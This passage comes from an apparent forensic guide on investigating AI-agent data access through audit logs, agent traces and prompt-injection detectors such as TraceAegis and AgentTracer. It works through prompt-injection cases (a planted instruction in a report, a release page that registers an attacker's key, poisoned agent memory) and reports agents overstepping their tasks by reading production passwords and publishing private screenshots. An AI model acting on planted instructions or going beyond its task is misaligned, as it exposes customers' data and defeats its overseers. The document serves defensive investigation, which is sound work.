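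The record count matters most when one request can return many records. The intruder in Cloudflare's Salesforce environment took the text of the company's support cases with a single export job. A log without a count might show that job as one successful request, the same as viewing one customer's record.

### Joining the logs

Entry B still doesn't show where the analyst signed in or whether she passed a second factor. The identity provider's log records both, and the session and token labels connect the two logs.

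Microsoft calls these labels linkable identifiers. Entra creates a session identifier when a person signs in interactively, and every session cookie, refresh token and access token that follows from that sign-in inherits it. Each access token also gets a unique identifier of its own. Microsoft's email, file-sharing and Teams services copy both into their audit logs, as does Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read Microsoft 365 data. An investigation goes roughly like this:

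1. Find the suspicious token in the sign-in log, and note its token and session identifiers.
2. Search the other logs for the token identifier, which returns what that one token did.
3. Search for the session identifier, which returns what every token from the same sign-in did.
4. Go back to the interactive sign-in that started the session, and check its address, device and second factor.

The same token identifier is called "UniqueTokenId" in the email log and "SignInActivityId" in the Graph log, so investigators have to match the two names when they search. This is still a large improvement over the earlier method, in which, according to Microsoft, its threat hunters had to combine tables in complicated ways, often with limited accuracy. In Microsoft's example, an attacker stole a user's credentials by intercepting a sign-in, started a new session, and then used Graph to create applications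 that would keep his access and take data out. Because his session had its own identifier, investigators could separate his actions from the victim's.

A copied token is harder to deal with because it keeps the same identifiers wherever it is used, so a search returns the thief's reads and the agent's in one list. Investigators would then have to separate the two by network address, if the log includes one, or by comparing the list with the agent's own record.

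Some companies also use a trace identifier. The agent's software creates one at the start of a run and attaches it to every request, and each service copies it into its log. The identifier distinguishes a single run from the others in the same session, which can last for weeks and cover many jobs. Because the caller supplies the identifier, a dishonest caller can leave it out or reuse an old one.

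### What breaks the join

Without a shared identifier, investigators have to match entries by time, which works only if the clocks agree. Suppose the agent ran on the analyst's laptop from 02:10 to 02:30, and the laptop's clock is two minutes slow. The laptop's records then show the agent stopping at 02:28, while the database's log shows reads until 02:30. At 200 reads a minute, about 400 reads appear to have happened after the agent finished, and an investigator could easily blame a thief for them. Time zones cause larger errors of the same kind, since a log in Chicago time is six hours behind one in UTC in November.

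A timestamp may also show when the system generated the log rather than when the action happened. Microsoft defines the time field this way in records from Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents. In the same documentation, Microsoft warns that one action can trigger several logged events, so counts from two systems may disagree even when nothing is wrong.

Microsoft says the linkable identifiers are also missing from some email log entries that combine several events and from entries that background processes generate. The device identifier appears only for computers that the company has registered or joined to its network. Microsoft also says, in an undated training page, that audit details for Copilot, its AI assistant, don't include the device's identity. These gaps matter in the analyst's case because the device's identity would connect a read to her laptop.

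A shared account can prevent investigators from tracing an action to a person by joining the logs, even when every identifier is present. If 20 analysts send jobs to one agent with one application credential, the token and session identify only the application. To find out who requested the work, investigators would need a task label or the agent's record of the request.

Investigators can join logs only as far back as the log that the company deletes soonest. *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview*, from Topedia, lists retention in Purview, Microsoft's audit log search product, as up to 180 days, or up to 365 with an E5 licence. A company can pay to keep some records for ten years. But *Control 1.7*, a third-party guide that cites Microsoft, lists a fixed one-year limit for records generated by service principals and other non-human entities. If that is right and an employee's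 agent signs in as an application, a company could have ten years of records of her actions but only one year of the agent's.

Investigators often start late. Infobae's *Una IA de Anthropic descubre fallas en un sistema de salud* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, without authorisation in June 2026. OpenAI detected the access in August. Services Australia, the agency responsible, learned of it on 10 September from an email to a general inbox. If the agency had kept its logs for only 60 days, it would have lost every entry from June by then.

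### Who writes the log and who can change it

The database should write the audit entry because it handles everyone's requests, including a thief's. The agent's own log can't replace that entry. The agent's software writes that log, so a crash can leave reads out, and a hijacked agent that can reach the file might follow an instruction to delete lines. A thief running his own script with a copied token would add nothing to the agent's log.

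It should then send the entry to a store that neither the analyst's account nor the agent can change. The Salesloft Drift intruders deleted their query jobs, and they would probably have deleted the event logs too if the stolen credential had let them.

A hash chain makes tampering easier to detect. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data changes the code. The logging system computes each entry's hash from the entry together with the previous hash:

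hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits entry 1,200, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute the chain from that point on, so the company also has to keep a copy of the latest hash where that person can't reach it. The chain protects only entries that were written, so if the database never logged a read, every hash will still match.

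Logs are hardest to protect from administrators, because somebody has to manage them. Microsoft says customers can't stop Copilot Studio from logging administrative activity, but they can disable audit logging across their whole environment in Purview. They can also set retention to zero days for the text that users and agents exchange. Customers may want these settings for good reasons, such as employee privacy, but an intruder with administrator rights might want them too. A change to the logging settings should therefore trigger an alert in a system that the same administrator doesn't control.

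### What current products record about agents

Microsoft's records for Copilot and the agents built on it come fairly close to entry B. The documented fields include the agent's identifier, name and version, the application the person used, and the name of the language model. Each record also lists the files, emails and other resources the agent accessed, whether it read, created or changed each one, and whether it succeeded. If a company policy blocked the access, the record can include that too. Such a list would be more useful to the analyst's team than a count, because they could compare each item with the task.

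The records contain identifiers for the user's prompt and Copilot's response, but not their text. For agents made in Copilot Studio, Microsoft stores the text separately and puts only the transcript's identifier in the audit log. Another Purview tool tries to retrieve the text that belongs to an event. An investigator with only the audit log could see that the analyst asked for something at 17:30 and which files the agent opened, but not what she asked for.

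Auditing is broader for agents that have their own identities. Microsoft manages these agents through Agent 365, where it tells customers to audit an agent "as you would a user". The audit covers exchanges between an agent and a person, an agent and its tools, and one agent and another. This should help when the renewals agent hands part of its job to a second agent, which a log of human activity would miss.

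Microsoft documents several gaps in its audit logging. Copilot Studio can't record audit events for users without a Microsoft 365 licence, and some of the channels people use to reach an agent aren't logged. Copilot interactions in Teams aren't audited when transcripts are off, according to the undated training page. Microsoft charges extra to log AI applications from other companies, based on the number of records, and keeps those records for 180 days. Unless a company has turned this logging on, it won't have these records when an employee pastes customer data into another company's chatbot.

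For agents that don't use Copilot, the Graph activity log is more helpful. It covers every request that Graph receives and processes for a customer, regardless of who made the program that sent it. But the customer must arrange to collect the log, and it covers only Microsoft's services. If the analyst's database comes from another vendor, Microsoft's logs may show the agent signing in, while the 4,000 reads appear only in that vendor's log.

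Anthropic's *Compliance API* describes two kinds of record for organisations that use Claude. The first, the Activity Feed, lists events such as someone creating a chat. Anthropic's sample entry gives the person's email address and user identifier, the network address, the client software, the time and the event type. This is enough to show that the analyst opened a chat and from which address. Anthropic's Chinese-language FAQ, *Compliance API 常见问题*, says that the feed contains no prompts or responses. Anthropic keeps the feed for six years and makes new events searchable within a minute. But the feed starts when the organisation first enables the API, so a company that enables it the morning after a burst won't find the burst in it.

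The second kind is the session transcript, which is far more detailed. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, a transcript contains prompts, responses and the content of tool calls, along with a verified user identifier, session and message identifiers, and timestamps. (Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work.) The investigators could match a tool call at 02:14 with the database's entry for the same minute and then read what the analyst had asked for.

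Coverage has changed quickly. An archived help page from March 2026 shows that Anthropic then left Cowork out of its audit logs, Compliance API and data exports, and advised against using Cowork for regulated work where a company needed an audit trail. Cowork kept its history on the employee's computer, so an investigation of a run from that month might depend on a laptop the employee controls. The later beta included Cowork but not Claude Code on the web or sessions that ran through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services.

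Anthropic's current documentation lists many more products, but some limits would still matter here. Anthropic captures sessions on an employee's computer only while she is signed in with her company's Claude Enterprise account, so a dishonest analyst could avoid leaving a transcript by using a personal account. An organisation that has only a developer account can query the Activity Feed but can't retrieve transcripts. A company that builds its own renewals agent on a developer account would therefore have to store the agent's instructions and tool calls itself. The same interface lets anyone with the right key delete chats and files, so the company needs to be careful about who has that key.

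| Record | What it shows about the agent | Does it contain the instruction? | Gaps the vendor documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Copilot audit log | Agent, version, application, and resources accessed | No, only identifiers for the messages | Some channels missing; extra charge for other companies' AI |
| Microsoft's Entra and Graph logs | User or application, session and token | No | Device identifier only for registered or joined computers |
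| Anthropic's Activity Feed | User, address, client software and event | No | Nothing from before the customer enabled it |
| Anthropic's session transcripts | User, session, and content of tool calls | Yes | Only certain products and enterprise accounts |

None of these would replace a good entry in the customer database's log, which is the most useful place to find out what the token was used to read. Microsoft's and Anthropic's logs are most useful for finding out who or what was using the token.

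### Copilot's missing file names

All of this assumes that the service logs every time somebody reads a record. In July 2025 Zack Korman, the chief technology officer of a software start-up, found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log showing that it had opened the file. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes this as access without a log entry, but heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes one that lacked the file's name. An investigator could at least tell from an entry without a file name that the employee had used Copilot at that moment.

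The flaw hid the use of access that people already had. It didn't give anyone access to new files, because Copilot can open only what the signed-in user can open. This would suit malicious insiders, as OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) also points out. For example, an employee preparing to leave could have had Copilot summarise confidential files, and a later search of the log for those files would have found nothing.

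Microsoft fixed the flaw but handled the disclosure badly. According to heise online, its engineers appeared to have released a fix by 10 July without telling Korman. On 2 August Microsoft told him an update would follow on 17 August. It declined to assign a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track a known flaw, because it generally doesn't do so for cloud products when customers have nothing to install. Korman pointed out that Microsoft had promised in 2024 to assign CVE numbers to critical cloud flaws even in those cases. Microsoft replied that it had rated this one "important", a step below critical. On 14 August it told him it didn't plan to notify customers either.

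That last decision is the hardest to defend. Customers had nothing to install, but they did need to stop treating a missing entry in their old logs as proof that nobody had read a file. Those logs may have been unreliable for a long time, since another researcher, Michael Bargury, had raised problems with the logging of Copilot's file access at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before Korman's discovery. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros ran its own test and found that the audit records listed the files again, which is reassuring only for new entries.

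### Epic and the patient records

The second case involves Epic, which makes software that holds patient records for hospitals and a patient portal called MyChart. PYMNTS's *Epic’s AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access* reports that Epic used Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to test how attackers might use open-source AI agents to reach confidential records. Epic's chief security officer, Stirling Martin, told The New York Times that certain MyChart configurations could let someone view patient records with no sign of it in the audit trail.

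The possible scale is large, since American hospitals and surgeries manage more than 320 million records with MyChart, according to Infobae. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, said at a conference in September 2026 that the company had paused hundreds of projects and that the security work would take about six more weeks. A day later, a spokeswoman said that Epic's development schedule hadn't changed since August, which makes it hard to tell how drastic the pause was. SC Media's *Epic pauses product development amid cybersecurity concerns* notes that Epic hasn't disclosed the exact nature of the bugs.

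Neither Faulkner nor Epic has said that anyone used the flaws against a real hospital. But a clean audit log would be poor evidence that nobody did, because the flaws could keep an intruder's activity out of the log. To check, a hospital would need a record made elsewhere, such as the traffic logs of its web servers or network equipment. Those may show that an unfamiliar address requested a lot of data, though probably not which patients' records it received.

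The test also did not establish whether an intruder could have changed records without leaving a trace. Hook (2026), in *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System*, quotes the Times reporter Christopher Rowland, who says this would be worse because an intruder could delete penicillin allergies from thousands of patients' records, and their doctors would have no way of knowing which records to distrust.

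Hospitals have gone further than most organisations in checking who reads what, but their methods all depend on the log. If an access isn't logged, software that looks for a reason behind each access can't flag it, and a behavioural baseline doesn't include it.

A company can test for these gaps in advance. The analyst's security team could create a fictitious customer, read that customer's record through every route they know of, including the web page, the programming interface, an export and each approved agent, and check that every read produced a log entry with the right fields. Repeating the test after each software update would catch some failures early. It would miss any route the team hadn't thought of, and Epic needed an AI model's help to find the one it had missed.

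### What an accurate entry leaves open

Suppose the company's log is complete, its clocks agree, and every field in entry B is correct. The team then knows that the renewals agent's token, from a session the analyst started, was used to read customer 48213's record under the fourth-quarter renewals task. If nearly all of the 4,000 records belong to that task, overreach is also unlikely.

A thief with a copy of the token, a hijacked agent or a dishonest analyst could still have produced the same entries.

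Microsoft's Copilot log has one field that records whether the system detected a prompt injection in a resource the agent opened, and another that records whether it detected a jailbreak attempt in the user's prompt. A positive result in the first field points the investigator to a particular document, but a negative result doesn't rule out an injection. An employee's ordinary request for a list of customers would probably trigger neither field.

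An accurate log entry identifies the credential that acted, and sometimes the job it was acting under, but not who set the goal. To establish that, the investigators need the text of the instructions the agent received and the material it read before the first of the 4,000 requests.

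## Agent traces: finding out whether the agent was given hostile instructions

A hijacked agent passes the checks described so far because it is the company's real agent, with a genuine identity, device and client. To establish a hijacking, investigators have to find the planted text in the agent trace and use the trace to show that the agent acted on it.

### What a trace contains

*LivePI* (2026), a test of how well agents resist prompt injection, evaluates each run using the user's prompt, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's final answer. Many traces also include reasoning records, the text a model generates about what to do next before it calls a tool.

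Some parts of a trace are more reliable than others. A gateway is a program that passes each call and result between an agent and its tools, and can record both. The agent doesn't write the gateway's record, so a hijacked agent can't leave out a call that went through it. The reasoning records and the final answer come from the model, which may have been following planted instructions when it wrote them. If the agent states in its final answer that it read ten accounts, the investigators should check that against the gateway's record.

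*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) shows one way to do this. The system makes the agent label the source of each value it passes to a tool. The agent might label a value incorrectly, for example by attributing an email address to the user's request when it appears only in an outsider's message. The system therefore searches the request and the retrieved documents for the value. Sequeira and Iqbal say these checks make the system less dependent on the agent's labels but don't remove that dependence.

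Gateway records have gaps too. If the agent writes and runs a script that sends the database 4,000 read requests, the gateway may record only a single call. Investigators would need the database's audit log to see the individual requests.

### Finding where a run departs from the request

Suppose the analyst asks an agent for a one-page summary of ten accounts. The gateway records this invented run:

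| Step | Tool call | Result | Does the request cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the ten accounts by name | Ten account numbers | Yes, as preparation |
| 2 | Read those accounts | Ten records | Yes |
| 3 | Open an outside market report linked in one record | Twelve pages of text | Yes, as background |
| 4 | List all accounts | 4,000 account numbers | No |
| 5 | Read the remaining accounts | 3,990 records | No |
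| 6 | Write the summary | One page on ten accounts | Yes |

The investigators can work through it like this:

1. Write down what the request allows: which actions, on which accounts, under what conditions. Include ordinary preparation, such as looking up account numbers.
2. Go through the calls in order and mark the first one that falls outside those limits. Here it is step 4.
3. Collect everything the agent had read by then, and note who wrote it. The analyst wrote the request, colleagues wrote the ten records, and a stranger wrote the market report.
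4. Search that material for anything that calls for the unexpected action. Suppose page nine of the report contains an instruction for AI assistants to collect every account on file before summarising.
5. Repeat the job several times in a test environment, with and without that passage.

The report came just before the change in behaviour, but that alone doesn't make it the cause. The passage on page nine is much stronger evidence because it calls for what the agent then did. If the agent read more widely in nine of ten repeat runs with the passage and in none without it, the case would be strong. One repeat of each wouldn't be enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same material. The investigators should also look for a later call that sends the records outside the company, since an outsider gains nothing from records that never leave it.

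A finished summary doesn't rule out a successful attack. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), another test of prompt injection, scores the user's task and the attack separately because an agent can complete both in one run. The analyst might receive a good summary and have no reason to complain.

An instruction in a document isn't always unauthorised, either. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for tracing prompt injection after an incident, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The file may supply the payee and the amount, but no new tasks. If the user asks the agent to configure a system according to a manual, the manual may supply the steps. So if the analyst had asked the agent to follow the market report's method, her request might have authorised step 4, even though that step was unwise.

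It is worth recovering every hostile step, not only the one that raised the alarm. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a repository. A planted instruction on the release page makes the agent register an attacker's access key and later clear its working memory. An investigator who looked only at the cleared memory would leave the attacker's key in place.

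### Learning an agent's normal runs: TraceAegis

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this search by learning what an agent's normal runs look like. It needs only each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, all of which a gateway can record. It doesn't need the user's prompt or the agent's reasoning, which a company may be unable or unwilling to collect.

One of the agents used to test TraceAegis directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, uses another tool to find which departments fit the patient's symptoms, and gets a visit checklist from each department. TraceAegis learns from past runs in four steps.

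1. It arranges the tools in levels. The keyword tool always comes first, so it goes on level 1, and the recommendation tool goes on level 2. The orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists can come in either order, so both go on level 3.
2. It splits each run into short units that follow the levels. A run that fetched both checklists becomes one unit ending in orthopaedics and another ending in psychiatry.
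3. A language model writes a rule for each unit, stating the conditions that led to the action. One rule might link knee pain to orthopaedics.
4. The model merges the rules for units that use the same tools in the same order. If another patient went to orthopaedics with arm pain, the merged rule covers knee pain and arm pain.

TraceAegis splits a new run into units in the same way. It flags the run if any unit is unfamiliar, for example if the agent fetched a checklist before looking up the keywords. If every unit is familiar, a language model compares the conditions with the learned rules. A run in which the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department would fail this comparison, even though the calls were in a normal order.

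The team tested the clinic agent and another agent that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences, caused by improper user requests or malicious tool responses. The other half followed familiar sequences but had the wrong content, such as recommending psychiatry for back pain.

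With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis caught 96% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93% of the abnormal purchasing runs. Without the learned structure, DeepSeek-V3 caught 78% and 76%. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but its other scores imply that, in a test on 300 normal runs per agent, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged about 10 clinic runs (3%) and 21 purchasing runs (7%). The choice of language model matters a great deal, because with Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 108 of the 300 normal clinic runs (36%).

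Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on a working agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The company's testers planted instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. In some runs the agent then wrote its report before verifying its findings, and in others it ran a script where it would normally have followed a link. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 such departures from the agent's normal behavior. The paper doesn't report how many of the company's normal runs it flagged, which a security team would need to know before using it.

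TraceAegis might miss the hypothetical run above. The agent reads one account after another whether it reads ten or 4,000, so the order of the calls may look normal. TraceAegis doesn't have the analyst's request, so it can't detect that she asked for only ten accounts unless that limit appears in the tool calls. An alarm also wouldn't show who caused the problem, since the abnormal runs in the tests included improper user requests and ordinary tool errors.

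### Asking a second model about each action

A different kind of check is to ask a second language model whether one of the agent's actions serves the user's request. A company can do this live, to block the action, or afterwards, with a stored trace. The second model is given the request, so it is more likely to detect the jump from ten accounts to 4,000.

Agent-Sentry uses a second model as a last resort. It first compares each action with patterns from earlier runs and with a list of familiar values, such as known recipients, and only 3.1% of its decisions reach the second model. Sequeira and Iqbal tested the second model by itself on 3,299 harmless runs and 2,081 successful attacks. With carefully tuned instructions, it wrongly blocked 2% of the harmless runs. With basic instructions, the same model wrongly blocked 18% and let through almost a quarter of the attacks. A company that uses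 a second model without tuning its instructions could therefore get much worse results than the best published results.

The full system wrongly blocked 3.6% of harmless runs whose tasks resembled those it had learned from, and about 36% of harmless runs in two test suites it hadn't learned from. Many requests in those suites left important details in a document, as in "pay the bill in this file", and some runs called tools in an order the system hadn't seen. The paper's abstract reports that Agent-Sentry allows 95.1% of harmless runs, but that figure comes from a version whose rules the team had fitted to the same runs it was tested on.

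AgentTracer also compares actions with the request, but it first turns the request into a structured list of permitted actions, targets and conditions. When Yao and colleagues replaced the list with a language model's direct judgement, the share of attacks in which AgentTracer found the exact point where the hostile text entered fell from 91% to 64%. In 100 runs without planted instructions, AgentTracer wrongly flagged 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%), so as many as 13 of the runs could have contained a false flag.

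| Method and test | Harmless activity wrongly flagged | Attacks or abnormal runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 3–7% of runs (implied by its scores) | 93–96% |
| Second model alone, tuned instructions | 2% of runs | 95% |
| Second model alone, basic instructions | 18% of runs | 76% |
| Agent-Sentry, familiar jobs | 3.6% of runs | 97% |
| Agent-Sentry, unfamiliar test suites | 36% of runs | 91% |
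| AgentTracer | 3.5% of steps | 97% |

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Some tests can't reveal false alarms. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) notes that all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a widely used test set, are attacks. A detector that flagged every action would therefore get a perfect score.

Investigators might also run software that detects hostile text on the documents the agent read. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that these detectors wrongly flagged from none to more than 90% of harmless tool outputs. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in one test, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. A typical false alarm was a message confirming a password change. If such a detector flags the market report, someone still has to read the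 flagged passage and check whether the agent followed it.

### Hijacked, or only beyond its task?

Agents often depart from a request even when no attacker is involved. In the 100 runs without planted instructions, AgentTracer flagged 38 steps. Yao and colleagues reviewed them by hand and found that 25 were real departures the agent had made by itself and 13 were false flags.

AgentTracer separates the two explanations by tracing the unexpected steps backwards. If they lead to outside material, such as a web page, it reports prompt injection. If they don't, it leaves open the possibility that the agent misunderstood the request or made an error. In tests on 600 successful attacks hidden among 9,000 ordinary tool calls, it found the exact entry point of the hostile text 94% of the time. Because all 600 cases were real attacks, the tests didn't measure how often AgentTracer would attribute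 an agent's own mistake to an innocent document, which is the error that matters most here. A harmless page can cause an agent to make a mistake, so a person should read the text before calling it an attack.

In NordLayer's November 2026 case of overreach, a coding assistant read a file of production passwords in ten sessions over three weeks. The trace links those reads to the project's own instructions and, before that, to the engineer's request. The assistant also collected environment variables, which traces back only to the password file being missing. Neither action traces back to an outsider's instruction.

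The investigators would still have to check who wrote the project's instructions, because the testers in the TraceAegis trial attacked through a configuration file. A detector that learns from past runs could have made things worse, since after several sessions it might have classified reading the whole password file as normal.

According to TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'*, the assistant also wrote "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output" and recommended replacing the exposed credentials. An investigator can check this against the tool output, which would contain the passwords. But the statement covers only one session, and an investigator who relied on it could have missed the other nine.

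NordLayer found the case with AI Scout, a product it sells for monitoring how employees use AI, so it has a commercial interest in the story. TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* describes the product's launch. TechRadar's account of the leak doesn't name the affected company or reproduce the trace, so readers can't check NordLayer's claim that no attacker was involved. The behaviour is plausible, though, and another vendor has reported something similar on a larger scale.

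That vendor, Glow, found more than 13,000 private screenshots from over 300 organisations in public code repositories, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*. Coding agents had put them there for human reviewers to see, because the agents' command-line tool couldn't attach images to a private project. In a reasoning record Glow published, one agent explained that images stored in the private project would appear broken to reviewers. An investigator can test that explanation, without trusting the agent's word, by trying to attach an image the same way. If the limitation is real, it gives an innocent reason for the upload.

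### When there is no usable trace

When an outsider runs the agent, the outsider holds its trace. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes an intruder's agent that took data from Azure Key Vault. Its first requests failed because they used the wrong version of the interface, and about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one. The victim's logs might show the failures and the success, but not the agent's instructions.

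A missing trace can still be a clue. If the company records every run of its renewals agent and has no run for 02:10, the 4,000 reads probably came from something other than that agent. The missing trace is much weaker evidence if employees also use agents that nobody records.

A trace may also lack the reasoning an investigator needs, because some agents don't expose it. The investigator might then have to link tool calls only by their order in time. When Yao and colleagues limited AgentTracer to this method, it found the entry point in 74% of cases instead of 91%.

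Privacy is a reason to store less of each trace. A full trace of the analyst's run would contain her prompts and perhaps 4,000 customer records, so storing it duplicates the data the company is trying to protect. Traces can contain passwords too. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found many exposed secrets in chat transcripts and agent memory files that developers had published by mistake. A company could keep the tool calls longer than the prompts and let only a few investigators open the full text. But if it deletes the prompts too early, it may not know what the analyst asked for.

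Even a complete trace can mislead if the hostile text looks like ordinary business text. Sequeira and Iqbal warn that their second model won't reliably catch a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number in it. A line in a customer file that says "renewal summaries must cover the whole region" could be a sales manager's policy or an attacker's instruction. The wording may not show which, so the team would have to find out who added the line. A dishonest employee could also plant the text herself and later claim that someone hijacked her agent.

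### Instructions that wait

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and an attacker can use these notes to make planted text take effect in a later session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and change its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. Suppose the renewals agent read such a document on 20 October and saved a note to include every account in any report after 15 November. Its runs would look normal until then. The trace from the night of the burst would show the agent consulting its own notes, which seem more trustworthy than a stranger's web page.

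Chu says such an attack may show no detectable anomaly either when the text enters or when it takes effect. Investigators who start after the damage may have a better chance of finding it, because they can search older traces for the call that wrote the note and then check what the agent had read before it. Yao and colleagues tried this on 45 attacks that crossed sessions and found the entry point in more than 85% of them, though they consider the sample too small for a general conclusion. Chu reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions or wait for a trigger, so detection rates for single runs are weak evidence of how often these attacks would be detected.

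The search works only if the company still has the older trace and the agent's software recorded changes to its memory. If the company deletes traces after 14 days, the one from 20 October will be gone before the burst happens. The investigators might then find the note but have no way to tell whether it came from the analyst, the agent's own mistake or an attacker's document.

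## Weighing the evidence: base rates and the order of an investigation

How often alerts on an account like the analyst's are right depends partly on the detector, but more on the base rate, which is the share of all observed activity that is compromise. Because takeovers are rare, people who ignore the base rate trust alerts far too much.

### Why most alerts are false

The classic treatment, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000), starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive. But 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, also test positive. Someone with a positive result therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

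The same formula applies to alarms, where I stands for an intrusion and A for an alarm:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so 20 records in a million are hostile. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms are still false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are real. Missing some intrusions reduces the share of real alarms much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms are real for a detector that catches 70% of intrusions, compared with 66% for one that catches them all.

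Axelsson's frequencies were assumptions, but later measurements are no more encouraging. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examined 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The centre's security team faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01% were associated with successful attacks. The centre runs an unusually open network, and the data left out alerts from individual computers, so the figure won't apply exactly to other organisations. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, still treats the base rate as a main cause of alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying proper attention to alerts.

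At least 27% of the Illinois alerts came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate explanation. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, reports that security staff also attribute most false positives to benign triggers. An agent working within its task fits this category well. Its 4,000 reads really are unusual for the analyst's account, so a detector better at spotting unusual reading would still flag them.

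### What agents do to the arithmetic

Suppose a company has about 6,700 accounts, or 200,000 account-days a month, where an account-day is one account's activity on one day. An outsider is using the account on four of those account-days. The company's detector catches 90% of the compromised account-days and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Then employees start using agents on 5% of account-days, and the detector wrongly flags 2% of those.

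| In an average month | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Real alerts | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| False alarms from ordinary work | 200 | 190 |
| False alarms from agent work | 0 | 200 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.8% | 0.9% |

An alert is now only half as likely to be real, even though the thieves and the detector haven't changed. All these numbers, including the 2%, are invented, but the alerts that Sophos traced to harmless agents make the direction of the change realistic.

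The company could bring the share of alarms that are real back to 1.8% by having the detector ignore every account-day with agent work. If thefts are spread evenly across account-days, the detector would raise 190 false alarms and 3.4 real ones. It would miss every theft on the days it ignored. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), which studies how exceptions build up in detection rules, notes that narrowing a rule changes it permanently, whereas triage deals with the alerts the rule has produced.

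### How long the alerts take

For *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked with the security team of a large internet company and ran a user study with ten practitioners. They report that a person needs 10 to 20 minutes to triage and investigate one high-severity alert. At that pace, the 394 alerts would take 66 to 131 hours a month, compared with 34 to 68 hours before the agents arrived.

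That estimate is rough, because the alerts in their study mostly concerned malware and similar attacks rather than record access. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security work, found no standard way to measure analysts' effort. Most industry figures measure the time until someone responded or finished, which includes time when nobody was working on the alert. Investigating a successful attack takes much longer. At the Illinois centre, staff detected 66% of successful attacks the same day, but the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average.

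One way to save time is to look at the most suspicious alerts first. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, scored alerts on five features:

- the severity that the rule's author assigned
- how many alerts affected the same machine or account within a short time
- how many different rules were involved
- how rare the alert was
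- whether alerts of that kind came at irregular times

The measure of ranking quality was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. The combined score's AUROC averaged 0.92 across eight datasets, compared with 0.87 for the best single feature and 0.72 for severity alone. With 390 false alarms, a typical real alert would have about 31 false ones ahead of it under the combined score and about 109 under severity alone.

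Agents might make this ranking less reliable. Uetz and colleagues count alerts from several different rules as a bad sign because harmless faults usually set off only one or two. But the coding agent that Sophos saw trying to download Python set off two different blocking rules in about ten minutes, with no attacker involved.

Software can also investigate. Li and colleagues' system, SherAgent, uses a language model to search logs backwards from an alert to its cause. It took under four minutes per case and succeeded in 92.2% of test cases. The company's earlier language-model tool had a high self-reported success rate, but a manual check confirmed only 64.7%, because the tool had written plausible reports that were wrong. Missing log data, which a better model can't recover, was one of the main reasons investigations failed.

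### How much a clue is worth

Experienced analysts make mistakes too. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that investigate security incidents, estimates that second-level analysts recognise 85–90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70–80% of false alarms. At the midpoints of these ranges, an analyst judges 87.5% of real attacks and 25% of false alarms to be real. The analyst is therefore 3.5 times as likely to call an alert real when it is a real attack as when it is a false alarm.

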